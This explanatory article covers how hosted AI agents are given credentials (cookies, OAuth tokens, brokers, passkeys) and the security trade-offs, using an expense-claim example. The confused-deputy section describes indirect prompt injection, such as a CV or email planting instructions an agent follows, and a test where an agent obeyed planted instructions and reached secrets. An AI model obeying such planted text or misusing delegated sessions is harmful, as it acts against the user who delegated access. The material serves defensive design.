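# Delegating account credentials and sessions to cloud-hosted AI agents

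## What an agent on a remote server needs in order to log in

A cloud-hosted AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for someone and runs on its provider's servers, not on the person's phone or laptop. Some of these agents work through APIs, the interfaces that online services offer to other software. Others operate a remote browser, a web browser on the provider's machine in which the agent clicks and types much as a person would. People now let both kinds work inside their email, shopping, banking and workplace accounts. Access to an account requires a credential, which is anything that proves the right to enter, such as a password, a cookie or a token. To delegate access to a hosted agent, a person therefore has to make a credential, or the use of one, available on a machine that someone else runs.

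Suppose an employee just back from a business trip asks a hosted agent to find the hotel receipts in her mailbox and file one expense claim, of at most 400 euros, on her employer's expense site. Her mail service supports OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to part of an account without sharing the password. The expense site doesn't support OAuth, so the agent will have to use the login page and web form as she does.

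### How a site recognises its user

HTTP, the protocol between browsers and web servers, is mostly stateless. A server handles each request by itself, and without some addition it would have to ask for the password again at every click. The addition is the cookie. Barth's *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (2011), the Internet standard for cookies, sets out the steps: the server sends the browser a short string, the browser stores it, and from then on the browser attaches it to every request it makes to that server. After a login the string is usually a session identifier, a value with no meaning of its own, which the server uses as a key to look up who signed in. At that point the password has done its work. The session cookie stands in for it until the cookie expires or the server cancels the session. (The IESG's *Protocol Action* (2025), a notice from the steering group that approves Internet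 standards, announced a successor to this text in December 2025.)

Software that connects without a browser uses tokens much as a browser uses cookies. An OAuth application sends an access token with each request, and the service checks it. Most such tokens are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes a bearer token as one that the client presents as it is, with no further proof of eligibility. Access tokens tend to be short-lived; the specification's example lifetime is half an hour. A refresh token lasts longer and lets the application get new access tokens, so it can keep working after the user has gone.

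Session cookies are usually bearer credentials too. Barth warns that encrypting and signing a cookie's contents does not stop anyone from moving the cookie to another browser and using it there.

Logging in establishes who someone is, but what that person may do is a separate matter. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes authenticating, which means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, from authorizing, which means granting someone access to certain information. It uses an airline to illustrate the need for different levels of authority. A reservation clerk may book and cancel seats, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger list, even though both can log in with a password in the same way.

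The difference between logging in and having permission rarely matters on a personal account, where one person logs in and may do everything, but it matters once an agent is involved. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes the service's decision as whether this agent may perform this action for this person at this time. To decide, the service needs to identify both the software and the user, and it needs some record of what the user meant to delegate. The expense site's login page collects only one identity and no record of what was delegated.

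### Four ways in

There are four common ways to log a hosted agent in to an account. They differ in what ends up on the provider's servers and in what makes the login stop working.

| Route | What the agent's provider holds | Where the lasting secret is | When access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user gives the agent her password | The password, and the session cookie that each login produces | With the user and the provider | When she changes the password and the site closes open sessions |
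| She signs in inside the remote browser, or someone copies a cookie into it | The session cookie | With the user | When the cookie expires or the site cancels the session |
| She connects the account through OAuth | An access token, often a refresh token | With the user and the service | When the tokens expire or she withdraws the connection |
| A credential broker acts for the agent | A short-lived substitute, or nothing reusable | With the broker | When the broker stops serving the agent, or its own credential lapses |

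Handing over the password is the simplest method, but it gives away the most access. The agent types the password into the login form, and from then on the provider can start new sessions whenever it likes. Many sites also ask for a one-time code, but an agent that can read the employee's mailbox can read any code the expense site sends there. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* lists emailed codes among the credentials agents handle. Passkeys, the cryptographic key pairs that replace passwords on some sites, block this method. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) notes that agents cannot use them directly.

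On the second route, the employee briefly takes control of the remote browser, types the password herself and gives control back. The provider need not store the password, although her keystrokes do pass through its machine. This leaves the remote browser signed in. Copying a cookie from her laptop has the same effect, for the reason Barth gives. The two variants differ when she later logs out. If she signed in separately on the remote browser, the site has two sessions, and ending the one on her laptop normally leaves the other open. If she copied the cookie, both browsers share one session, so a site that cancels the session on logout signs both out.

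OAuth works well for giving an agent access to a user's mailbox. The agent's provider sends the user to the mail service's own page, where she signs in and approves a list of named permissions, called scopes. The mail service then issues tokens to the provider. The user can later cancel that connection without changing her password. Each mail service defines its own scopes, which limits how narrowly she can restrict access. If the narrowest scope that fits is "read mail", an agent that needs three hotel receipts gets access to all her mail.

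A credential broker holds the credential and makes approved requests for the agent, so the agent never sees the credential. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI in healthcare, describes a simple one. The designers had found keys scattered through their agents' configuration files, some readable by any user of the machine, so they moved the keys into a small companion program next to each agent. The agent sends its request to the companion without a key, and the companion adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. Someone who takes over the agent can use the companion, within its limits on destinations, size and rate, but cannot take the key.

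Other designs differ in what they let the agent hold. In Hartman's *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (2026), an Internet-Draft intended to inform rather than set a standard, the broker issues the agent short-lived proxy credentials with narrow permissions. *SUDP* (2026) goes further, delegating a single authorized operation and returning only the result. There is some evidence that keeping reusable credentials from the agent works in practice. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested a vault that let the agent's code complete an authenticated call by naming a connector. The code never held a reusable credential, and unrelated destinations received no credential. The test used the researchers' own accounts and read-only requests, so it bears on whether the key stays secret. The paper places the remaining risk in decisions such as which actions to authorize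 and when to ask a human.

The expense site is harder for a broker to handle than the mailbox because it has no API. The broker has to log in with her password, which produces an ordinary session cookie. If that cookie ends up in the agent's remote browser, the broker has protected little besides the password. Brokers were also far from universal in March 2026, when *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) described credential handling in agent software as still ad hoc.

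### Acting as the user, or for her

The first two routes amount to impersonation. Jones and colleagues define the term for tokens, saying that when A impersonates B, A has B's rights within some defined context and the service cannot tell them apart. Under delegation, A keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that A is acting for B. A token can represent delegation by naming the user as its subject and the agent as the actor.

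On the expense site, the agent can only impersonate the user. If it files a claim for 4,000 euros when she asked for at most 400, her employer's records show that she filed it. South writes that agents that operate browsers bypass the controls services have built into their APIs, and that telling their actions from the user's is nearly impossible. Delegation would let the records show that the agent acted for her, but it would not by itself limit the agent's access, since a token can name the agent and still give access to the whole account. Impersonation can also be restricted. Jones and colleagues allow for limits on scope and time, and even for a credential that works only once.

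Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program and user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. For the employee's errand, the agent needs only to read a few receipts and submit one claim of up to 400 euros, with access that expires once the claim is in. Neither of her accounts offers such limited access. Her session on the expense site lets the agent do anything she can do there, and the 400-euro limit exists only in the agent's instructions.

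It can be hard to know in advance which accounts an agent will need. If a user asks it to find a hotel receipt, nobody knows beforehand whether the receipt came from the hotel, a booking site or a colleague who paid and forwarded the bill. South notes that setting permissions in advance for a flexible agent is in tension with least privilege, and that asking the user each time leads people to approve without reading.

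### Confused deputies

An agent with too much access is dangerous even when it is loyal, because other people can get it to use that access for them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics, so it had permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave that name to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there, although the user could not have changed the file directly. Hardy stresses that the compiler's code had been correct until Tymshare gave it that extra permission.

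The compiler never chose which permission to use. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user." The paper compares it to a door that has no key and opens when the right person walks up. Cookies work the same way. Barth points out that a page from one site can cause a browser to send a request to another, and the browser will attach the second site's cookies whoever wrote the request. The first site can therefore choose an action that the user's login at the second site authorizes.

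An agent combines both problems in a single program that follows instructions in ordinary language. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no access to the system puts instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. A language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data, only a sequence of text that it continues, and David C concludes that such models are "inherently confusable" deputies. Hardy's compiler could be fixed because a program can be made to specify which of its permissions it is using. With a language model, on this argument, designers can reduce the chance of confusion and limit the harm, but should not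 count on eliminating confusion.

Anyone who knows the employee's email address can send text that her agent will read, possibly while it holds a live session with her employer. David C relays a rule that a model processing information from some party should drop to that party's privileges. Applied strictly, the agent would lose access to the expense site as soon as it opened a stranger's email. This is safe but inconvenient, since the errand is to carry facts from email to the expense site. A broker does not remove the problem, because a misled agent can ask it for the wrong thing. According to *SUDP*, such an agent can at most propose operations, which still need explicit authorization. This shifts the burden to whoever grants that authorization.

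### What changes when the agent runs on a server

A hosted agent also gets permissions from the server it runs on. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes cloud agents that inherit keys, network access and system permissions from their servers, whether or not the task requires them. Goel built a small test agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and ran it ten times in each of four risky situations. Before any defences were added, it followed instructions planted in files in 90% of runs and reached secrets left in its environment in all of them. These results don't show how often commercial products fail, because the agent was deliberately simple, used an older model and ran only ten times per situation. They do support Goel's narrower point that the agent needed no software flaw to reach those secrets, because the server had already made them available.

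The employee's own session on her laptop mostly runs while she is sitting there, but the agent's session can run while she is away. South describes agents that act hours or days after the instruction, when asking the user for approval is impractical and the first access token has long expired. The provider then needs a refresh token or a lasting cookie, and either can stay valid after the task is done. Barth suggests two weeks as a reasonable lifetime for a typical session identifier. With that lifetime, a claim filed on Monday evening could leave a signed-in browser on the provider's server until the Monday after next, unless the provider deletes it or the site ends the session sooner. Saltzer and Schroeder note that withdrawing permission in the middle of a job may severely disrupt the user, while letting the job finish may be unacceptable.

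The provider, a third party, also holds the session. The employee cannot inspect the machine, so she depends on the provider to keep her cookies separate from other customers' and to delete them when it says it will. Because a bearer credential works from any computer, a copy taken from the provider works as well as the original. Her employer gave her the account but may never have agreed to this arrangement, and it sees only that she has signed in.

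The provider decides where its servers run, so an employee in Lisbon may appear on the expense site as a login from Virginia, and the authorities in both places may claim a say in who can demand the data. The site's security team has a more immediate problem, because a session opened by her agent can look the same as one opened by a thief with her password. Both can appear as a correct login from an unfamiliar machine abroad.

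## From shared passwords to OAuth, before 2025

Long before AI agents existed, machines in data centres were logging in to American banks with customers' correct passwords. From the early 2000s, budgeting services offered to show people all their accounts in one place, and most of these services got the figures by signing in to each bank as the customer.

### Reading the bank's pages with the customer's password

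Zehner (2022) explains screen scraping with the example of the budgeting site Mint. A customer gave Mint the username and password for her online bank. Mint's owner, Intuit, used them to log in to the bank's customer site and collect her transactions, which Mint turned into a budget. Intuit was acting as a data aggregator, a company that collects account data from many banks on behalf of apps.

Scraping required only that the bank have a website, and aggregators often didn't ask the bank's permission. According to *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2023), a proposed rule from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), scraping let open banking, the sharing of financial data with the customer's authorization, grow quickly in the United States. In the final rule, published under the same title in 2024, the bureau estimated that at least 100 million consumers had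 let a third party into their accounts by 2022, and that third parties accessed or tried to access those accounts at least 50 billion times that year. Not all of this access was scraping. The Congressional Research Service's *CFPB Proposes New Regulation on Consumer Data Rights* cites a bureau estimate that about half of third-party access went through APIs at the time of the proposal.

An app that logged in with a customer's bank password could read everything she could see on the bank's site, even if it needed only a month of transactions. If the site let her move money, the app could try to do that too. The password also kept working after she stopped using the app. The bank kept no list of which services were using the password, so the only sure way to end one app's access was to change the password, which cut off all the others. She then had to give the new password to each service she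 wanted to keep.

Banks could not easily tell an aggregator from a customer. In late 2015, several large retail banks took steps that temporarily disrupted scraping. Their motives are hard to separate. The CFPB acknowledges that banks may restrict data to protect their market position and that third parties may collect more data than their products need. TD Bank and PNC both sued the aggregator Plaid for trademark infringement in 2020. Facebook had already sued a company that entered accounts with the users' permission, in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*.

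By then few people defended the method. The CFPB began a formal inquiry in 2016 and published nine principles the next year, which did not change any existing guidance, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB Outlines Principles for Third-Party Data Access* (2017). Yodlee (2021), itself a large aggregator, told the bureau that relying on customers' credentials was "a significant vulnerability" and asked for a managed move away from it. The bureau says change was slow because each bank had to choose to build something safer and then agree on terms with the companies that would use it.

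### Two attempts to make banks open a separate door

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which member states had to apply from January 2018, obliges banks to let licensed third parties read payment accounts and start payments when the customer agrees. The technical rules under it, in force since September 2019, require the third party to identify itself to the bank. A bank can build a dedicated interface or let identified third parties use the customer's one, so third parties can still use customer logins, but no longer anonymously. The rules also limit how long a third party can keep reading an account before the customer must prove her identity again. The limit was 90 days at first and has been 180 days since July 2023.

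Section 1033 of the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 gives US consumers a right to their account information in electronic form, but the CFPB did not issue a final rule to implement it until October 2024. The rule would have required most banks and card issuers to supply the information, without charge, to third parties the consumer had authorized. Banks could not comply by letting third parties scrape their sites. Third parties could collect only what the requested product reasonably needed, for at most a year before asking again. They had to give consumers a way to revoke authorization, and after a revocation they had to stop using and keeping data that the product no longer needed. The rule concerned information and, unlike PSD2, gave third parties no general power to make payments.

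No bank has yet had to comply with the CFPB's Section 1033 rule, which Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) says "exists on paper, but not in practice." The CFPB began to reconsider the rule in August 2025. On 29 October a federal court in Kentucky postponed the compliance dates until the bureau finishes, finding the plaintiffs likely to win on several claims, according to the law firm Orrick's *District court halts CFPB from enforcing Section 1033 rule* (2025). On 30 March 2026 the appeals court paused the appeals to wait for the new rule, according to Orrick's *Sixth Circuit pauses appeals challenging CFPB’s open banking rule pending rulemaking* (2026). The first compliance date passed without effect two days later.

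In August 2026 the bureau sent a replacement to the White House for review. Its text was still not public on 10 August, when PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported that the bureau had considered letting banks charge for access after a certain number of free requests. Fees could encourage scraping, since an aggregator that has to pay for the interface has a reason to go back to the free login page. For agents, the question of who qualifies as a consumer's authorized representative may matter more. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) lists it among the issues the bureau reopened. The statute's definition of a consumer already includes "an agent, trustee, or representative", though Congress did not have software that acts by itself in mind when it wrote those words.

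### The authorization-code flow

Websites outside finance also asked for users' passwords to other services. In the mid-2000s, a new social network might ask for a member's webmail password so that it could find her friends in her address book. Web developers published OAuth 1.0 in 2007 as a remedy, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards, published OAuth 2.0 in 2012. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* gives the example of a website that prints a user's private pictures without gaining full control of her photo account.

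OAuth 2.0 has several procedures for issuing tokens, and the authorization-code flow is the usual one when a person grants access to a web service. In the example below, the employee connects her mailbox to the hosted agent using a version of this flow that includes Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), an addition from 2015.

1. The agent's provider makes up a long random string, the verifier, and keeps it. It computes a hash of the verifier, the challenge, and sends the employee's browser to the mail service's authorization page. The request carries the provider's registered identifier, the scopes it wants, the address to return to, the challenge and a second random value, the state.
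2. The employee signs in on the mail service's own page, with a password, a passkey or whatever else the service accepts. The provider sees none of this.
3. The mail service shows her who is asking and for which permissions. She approves or refuses.
4. The mail service sends her browser back to the provider's return address with a short authorization code and the state value. The provider checks that the state is the one it sent, which stops an attacker from slipping a code from some other login into hers.
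5. The provider's server contacts the mail service directly, without the browser. It sends the code and the verifier and proves its own identity, often with a secret it received when it registered. The mail service hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge from step 1. If they match, it returns an access token and its lifetime, and often a refresh token.
6. The provider attaches the access token to each request to the mail API, which checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the request.
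7. When the access token expires, the provider sends the refresh token to the mail service and gets a new one. The employee does not have to do anything.

The detour through a code keeps the tokens out of the browser's address bar, where they could end up in the browsing history or a log. The code passes through the browser, but it works once, and the 2012 standard recommends that it last no more than ten minutes. That left a gap on phones. A malicious app could register itself for the same return address as a genuine one, catch the code and exchange it first. An app installed on a phone cannot keep a secret from the phone's owner, so the proof of identity in step 5 was of little help. PKCE closes the gap with the relation

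challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier)),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and BASE64URL writes its output in characters that are safe in a web address. Someone who intercepts both the code and the challenge still lacks the verifier, and there is no practical way to run SHA-256 backwards to find it. South notes that MCP, the protocol for connecting AI models to outside tools, makes PKCE mandatory. OAuth 2.1, which gathers the core standard and the security advice that followed it into one text, was still a draft in June 2026.

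PKCE protects only the code exchange. It does not protect against the later theft of tokens from the provider's database, or against a dishonest application that runs the flow correctly and persuades the user to press "allow". Step 2 is also private only if the employee signs in on her own device, not in the agent's remote browser.

### Limiting access and taking it back

A scope is a short string in a request, such as "mail.read". The service may grant less than the application asked for, and must then report what it granted. When the application refreshes its token, it can ask for fewer scopes but cannot add any that the user did not approve. Because each service defines its own scopes, a "read" scope can cover a single folder at one service and years of correspondence at another.

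Access tokens expire quickly, but refresh tokens can last for months, and the core standard has no field for the service to state when one will expire. A May 2026 draft on the IETF list would add one field for the refresh token's expiry and another for the expiry of the user's authorization as a whole. The user can also end access by removing the provider on the service's page of connected applications. This leaves her other applications working, which was not possible for customers in the scraping era.

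The application can also give up its own access. Under RFC 7009, a 2013 standard, it sends the token to a revocation address at the service, which checks that it issued the token to that application and then cancels it. If the application sends a refresh token, the service should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same grant. If it sends only an access token, the service may leave the refresh token active, so a provider can believe it has disconnected while it can still get new access tokens. A careful hosted agent would revoke its refresh token as soon as the expense claim was submitted, but RFC 7009 doesn't require it to.

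Cancellation does not always take effect immediately. Some services issue random access tokens and look them up in a central record at every request, so they can refuse tokens as soon as they are cancelled. Others issue signed tokens that contain all the necessary information, and each API checks the signature itself. This is faster and avoids a central bottleneck, but an API that doesn't also check for cancellation will accept a cancelled token until it expires. The usual compromise is to give tokens short lifetimes. Revocation also does not retrieve data the application has already copied, which is why the CFPB's rule had separate limits on keeping data.

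### Four later standards

As users connected more services to each other, they ran into problems that the 2012 design had left unsolved. The IETF dealt with these problems one at a time.

An access token in the original design does not have to record who is using it. Token exchange (RFC 8693, from 2020) lets a program hand one token to the authorization server and receive another that is better suited to the next step. Jones and colleagues cover both impersonation and delegation. Which of them results depends on the request, as Descope's *OAuth Token Exchange*, a guide from an identity-software company, explains. A program that presents only a token for the user gets a token for impersonation. A program that also presents a token for itself can receive one that names both parties. For the employee's mailbox, the contents of such a token might be:

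```
{
  "iss": "mail-service",
  "sub": "employee-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "expense-agent" },
  "aud": "mail-api",
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "exp": 1774886400
}
```

The "sub" field identifies the subject (the employee) and "act" the actor (the agent). The "exp" field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 16:00 UTC on 30 March 2026. A token for the user can also carry a "may_act" field, which names in advance who is allowed to exchange it. If the agent passes the work on, a new "act" field can enclose the old one to preserve the history. Under the standard, services must base their decisions only on the subject and the current actor, though they may log the earlier actors.

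Few organizations give their agents an identity to put in that field. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that 21.9% of organizations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Even organizations that want to use "act" have no consistent way to do so across token formats, according to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), one of several drafts meant to fix this for agents.

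A second problem is that several services may accept the same bearer token. If a company's mail, calendar and file services all do, an attacker who takes over the calendar server can use the tokens sent there to access their owners' mail. RFC 8707, also from 2020, lets the application state which service it wants a token for. The authorization server can record that service in the token's "aud" (audience) field, and any other service should reject the token. This protects against a server that misuses the tokens it receives, but it does not restrain the application, which can request a token for each service the user has approved.

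Scopes are also poor at expressing amounts. A service can define a "payments" scope, but to permit only a payment of one sum to one shop, it would need a new scope for every purchase. RFC 9396, from 2023, lets the application instead send a structured description with a type, the actions it wants and any other fields the service defines. One of its examples is a payment of 123.50 euros to a named merchant. The service can show those details on the consent page and then enforce them. If the employee's expense site supported this, the provider could ask for permission to submit one claim of at most 400 euros, and the agent could not exceed that limit. But the service has to define the type, display it in a way people understand and check it on every request, which is much more work than checking for a scope in a list.

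The fourth standard, RFC 9449, also from 2023, describes a way to counter token theft by binding a token to a cryptographic key. It is usually called DPoP, for "demonstrating proof of possession". The application creates a key pair and keeps the private key, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every request, the application sends a signed proof that contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The API checks that the proof was signed with the key bound to the token and that it belongs to this request. Someone who finds the token in a log file cannot use it without the private key.

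How much DPoP helps a hosted agent depends on where the provider keeps the key. If the key is on the same server as the token, an attacker who can read one can probably read both. If it is in separate hardware that only produces signatures, an attacker cannot copy it, but one who controls the server can still get requests signed until the break-in ends. DPoP also does not protect against an agent following instructions hidden in an email, because the agent signs the resulting requests with the right key.

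### Asking Gmail for three receipts

Google offers more than a dozen scopes for Gmail. These are the ones that come closest to the employee's errand, along with some broader ones:

| Gmail scope | What it allows | For the hotel receipts |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | Labels and headers such as sender, subject and date, but no message text | Can suggest which messages are receipts, not what they say |
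| gmail.readonly | Reading all messages and attachments, and the settings | Sufficient, and opens the whole mailbox |
| gmail.modify | Reading, writing and sending, but not permanent deletion | Lets the agent write to others as the employee |
| gmail.send | Sending only | Cannot find anything |
| Full access | Everything, including permanent deletion | Far too much |

The narrowest scope that does the job is gmail.readonly, which also gives access to messages from her doctor and bank and to password-reset links from other sites. Google classes the scope as "restricted", so an application must pass a review before it can request it from the general public. Google also cancels refresh tokens with Gmail scopes when the user changes her password.

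Google has made narrower scopes for other uses. One scope for Google Drive, its file storage service, covers only files that the application created or that the user chose to open with it. Gmail add-ons, small programs that run inside the mailbox, can use a scope that reveals only the message the user has open while the add-on is running. This would work for an employee who opened each receipt herself, but not for an agent that has to search the mailbox while she does something else.

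A structured permission of the RFC 9396 kind could go further, for instance by allowing only messages that arrived between 1 and 31 March from certain senders. The mail service could check both conditions, but the employee may not remember which booking site she used, and the hotel may have sent its receipt in April. A permission limited to hotel receipts is harder still to enforce, because it depends on what each message contains. If the agent reads the mail to decide which messages qualify, it needs access to the mailbox before anyone can work out which parts it should have access to. The mail service could do the sorting itself and release only the results, but it would make its own mistakes about what counts as a receipt.

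As a crude alternative, the employee can find the three messages herself and forward them to the agent. This gives the agent exactly the access it needs, but she still has to do half of the work she wanted to delegate.

### What OAuth takes for granted

OAuth is designed to have a person at a browser in steps 2 and 3. Her approval covers everything the application does later within the approved scopes, for as long as the refresh token lasts. This was reasonable for a photo-printing application, whose need for photos is known from the start. The access an agent needs may become clear only halfway through its task, when nobody is there to approve it. South judges that the existing framework works well when the user is present and the agent stays within one organization's systems, but may fall short when agents work unattended or across organizations.

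OAuth also assumes that someone can predict what an application will do. Users have always granted broad scopes, and with honest applications this mostly went well because their code did only a few things. A program written to import flight bookings into a calendar could read all of a user's mail, but it had no code for sending her tax return to a stranger. An agent decides what to do from the text in front of it, which removes most of that limit and leaves only the scope to restrict it. South notes that a button click clearly records what the user wanted, while an agent has to work out the extent of its authority from a forwarded email or a photographed invoice. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth has no mapping from scopes to what an agent is able to do.

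The 2012 flow joins one user, one application and one service. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles this single hop well but lacks a way to chain several. For example, the agent's provider might send the hotel receipts to another company's software to extract the amounts, and that company might use a third. They argue that each step should pass on less authority than it received. Token exchange lets a program request a narrower token for the next one in the chain, but it leaves the decision to each authorization server's policy. The IETF's working group now has delegation to automated agents on its programme, including agents that act across several organizations.

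Finally, OAuth requires the service to build an authorization page, define the scopes and run an API behind them. PSD2 places that kind of duty on banks with payment accounts in Europe, and the CFPB's rule would have done something similar in the United States, but neither covers an employer's expense site. There the agent has a login page and a form, and the employee can either give it her password or sign in for it, much as Mint's customers could twenty years ago.

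## Passkeys and sessions bound to a device

If the employee's company replaces passwords on its expense site with passkeys, she has no password to give the agent, and signing in on its behalf inside the remote browser also becomes difficult. She can still connect her mailbox, because she does that through OAuth from her own laptop, where her passkey works.

### Registering a passkey and signing in with it

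A passkey consists of a private key, which makes signatures, and a public key, which can only check them. The private key is stored in an authenticator, which can be a chip in a laptop, a phone, a USB security key or software. *Web Authentication* (2026), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard usually called WebAuthn, sets the rules for using passkeys on the web. Level 3 became a W3C Recommendation on 25 August 2026, and a first draft of Level 4 followed three weeks later.

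To register, the employee signs in to the expense site, perhaps with her old password. The site sends her browser a random challenge and its own identifier, a domain name such as expenses.example. She touches the fingerprint reader, and the authenticator creates a key pair for that identifier alone. Her browser returns the public key, and the site stores it with her account. A thief who copies the site's database gets public keys, which cannot be used to sign in.

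When she comes back to sign in:

1. The site generates a new random challenge of at least 16 bytes and sends it to her browser.
2. The browser writes a short record, the client data, with the challenge and the address of the page that made the request. The page cannot choose what the browser writes there as its address.
3. The browser passes a hash of the client data to the authenticator, along with the site's identifier. It rejects an identifier that does not match the page's own domain, apart from related sites that the identifier's owner has approved.
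4. The authenticator finds the key for that identifier and checks that someone is there. A touch is enough to test for user presence. Some sites also require user verification, which takes a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. The site learns the result but does not receive the fingerprint.
5. The authenticator signs, and the browser sends the signature to the site.
6. The site checks the signature with the stored public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it sent and that the address is its own.

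The signature in step 5 is

signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data)),

where ‖ joins two strings. The authenticator data contains a hash of the site's identifier and flags that report the presence test and the user verification.

A phishing page at expenses-example.com can look exactly like the real site, and an employee who types a password there gives it to the attacker. Passkeys prevent this because there is nothing to type, the authenticator holds no key for the false domain, and the browser blocks that domain from using the real one's identifier. Some phishers relay messages between the victim and the real site as they arrive, which defeats one-time codes but not passkeys, because the signature would cover the wrong address. An old signature cannot be reused because each sign-in has a new challenge, and a passkey cannot be reused across sites because the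 authenticator makes a separate key for each one. W3C warns that malicious code running on the real site can undo all of these protections.

### Copies on other devices

In the original design, a private key never left the authenticator that made it, so losing a phone could mean losing the account. The W3C standard recommends registering several passkeys per account and defines no way to back one up. Companies such as Google and Apple have built their own syncing outside the standard. The standard does define flags in the signed data that show whether a passkey can be backed up and whether it currently is, so a site can insist on a passkey that stays on one device. In one of the standard's examples, an employer mails its staff a security key that already holds such a passkey.

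Syncing a passkey preserves its protection against phishing, since a copied key still works only for its own site. But syncing lets more machines use the key and changes who controls access to it. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Chrome takes each new device through an onboarding procedure in which Google's cloud authenticator checks the device's identity and that the user has the device. The passkeys in her Google account are then available on it.

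In principle, the employee could sign in to her Google account on the remote browser and bring her passkeys along. This would be a poor choice because the agent needs only one site to file her expense claim, but her passkeys for every synced site would be within reach of the provider's machine. They would be protected there by whatever PIN or screen lock was required during onboarding.

### Reaching the key from a remote browser

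The employee's passkey is on her laptop or phone, but the page that needs a signature is open on a server. A browser in a data centre can't use a USB key plugged into her laptop. WebAuthn lets a user sign in on one device with a passkey on another, a method that Corbado, a company that sells passkey software, calls the hybrid transport. Typically the user scans a QR code with her phone, which then sends out a Bluetooth signal that the machine running the browser must receive before the login can continue. The employee can scan the code from the picture of the remote browser on her laptop screen, but the server is too far away to receive her phone's signal.

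This is inconvenient for hosted agents, but without the test, a phisher could start a login on his own computer, send the employee the QR code and wait for her to scan it. W3C warns more generally that people can be tricked into approving requests that someone else started remotely, even when the authenticator checks for a touch.

Companies that rent out cloud browsers for agents mostly tell customers to avoid passkeys. Kernel's managed login service does not support them, so the login fails if the employer's sign-in provider requires one. Browserbase advises customers to turn off passkey prompts, because the prompts need user interaction that automated sessions do not support. Customers do this by attaching a virtual authenticator, software that replaces a real one, so that the prompt never blocks the agent.

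AWS's *Enabling WebAuthn redirection support in Amazon WorkSpaces Secure Browser* describes a remote browser, made for company staff rather than AI agents, that lets users sign in with the security key, fingerprint reader or passkey on their own device. The service forwards the sign-in request from the remote session to that device, according to AWS's *Using WebAuthn redirection in remote browser sessions*. The user needs a recent version of Chrome or Edge, and an administrator must set a browser policy on the user's device that names the remote service.

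The policy exists because forwarding conflicts with the protection against phishing. *WebAuthn remoteClientDataJSON Extension* (Kumar, Dixon and Jamal), a proposal from the team behind Microsoft's Edge browser, describes how a login fails when the user opens a remote desktop in a web page. The expense site, open on the remote machine, requests a signature. The remote machine forwards the request to the remote-desktop page in the user's local browser, which writes that page's address into the client data. The authenticator signs it, but the check fails because the expense site expected its own address. The local browser can't tell from the request whether the page is an honest remote desktop or a phishing page relaying a login.

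Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome and Edge, has long had a non-standard extension that lets approved pages substitute the remote address. The local browser still writes the rest of the client data, and any difference in field order or spacing changes the hash and breaks the signature. The new extension, which is in the Level 4 draft, lets the remote-desktop page supply the complete client data, and the browser passes it on unaltered. *Intent to Prototype* (Chromestatus, 2026) announced a Chromium prototype in April. Unit 42, which had written its own substitute, noted that no shipping browser had the extension yet.

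With the extension on, the local browser no longer checks that the site's identifier fits the address. Kumar and colleagues write that the browser must trust the remote-desktop page to have done this honestly. The draft therefore turns the extension off by default, forbids a setting that allows it for every page, and recommends against asking the user for permission on the spot. Using the extension with a hosted agent would mean trusting the agent's provider with requests for any site where the employee has a passkey. She would still have to touch the sensor each time, but a provider that had been broken into, or an agent that had followed a planted instruction, could send her a prompt for her bank while she was expecting one for the expense site. She would have to catch this by reading the prompt, and the proposal has not settled how browsers should word it.

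The remote browser could also have its own passkey. W3C's draft allows an authenticator to keep its keys on a server. It also describes virtual authenticators for testing websites, which can be set to pass every presence test and user verification. If the employee once got the remote browser signed in, and the expense site let her add a second passkey, software on the provider's side could hold it. She could later delete that passkey and keep her own. But the site would record a user as present when nobody was, and the agent could do everything her account allows. Login prompts rest on the assumption that a human is at the keyboard, as Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, wrote when he announced its working group on agents. A site can ask an authenticator for evidence of its make and model, and could use this to reject software like the provider's.

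### What the cookie still allows

The last step of the standard's sign-in procedure is for the site to do whatever it normally does after a login, such as setting cookies. Unless the site takes further steps, that cookie is a bearer credential, so someone with a copy can take over an employee's account an hour after she signs in, even if she used the strongest passkey available.

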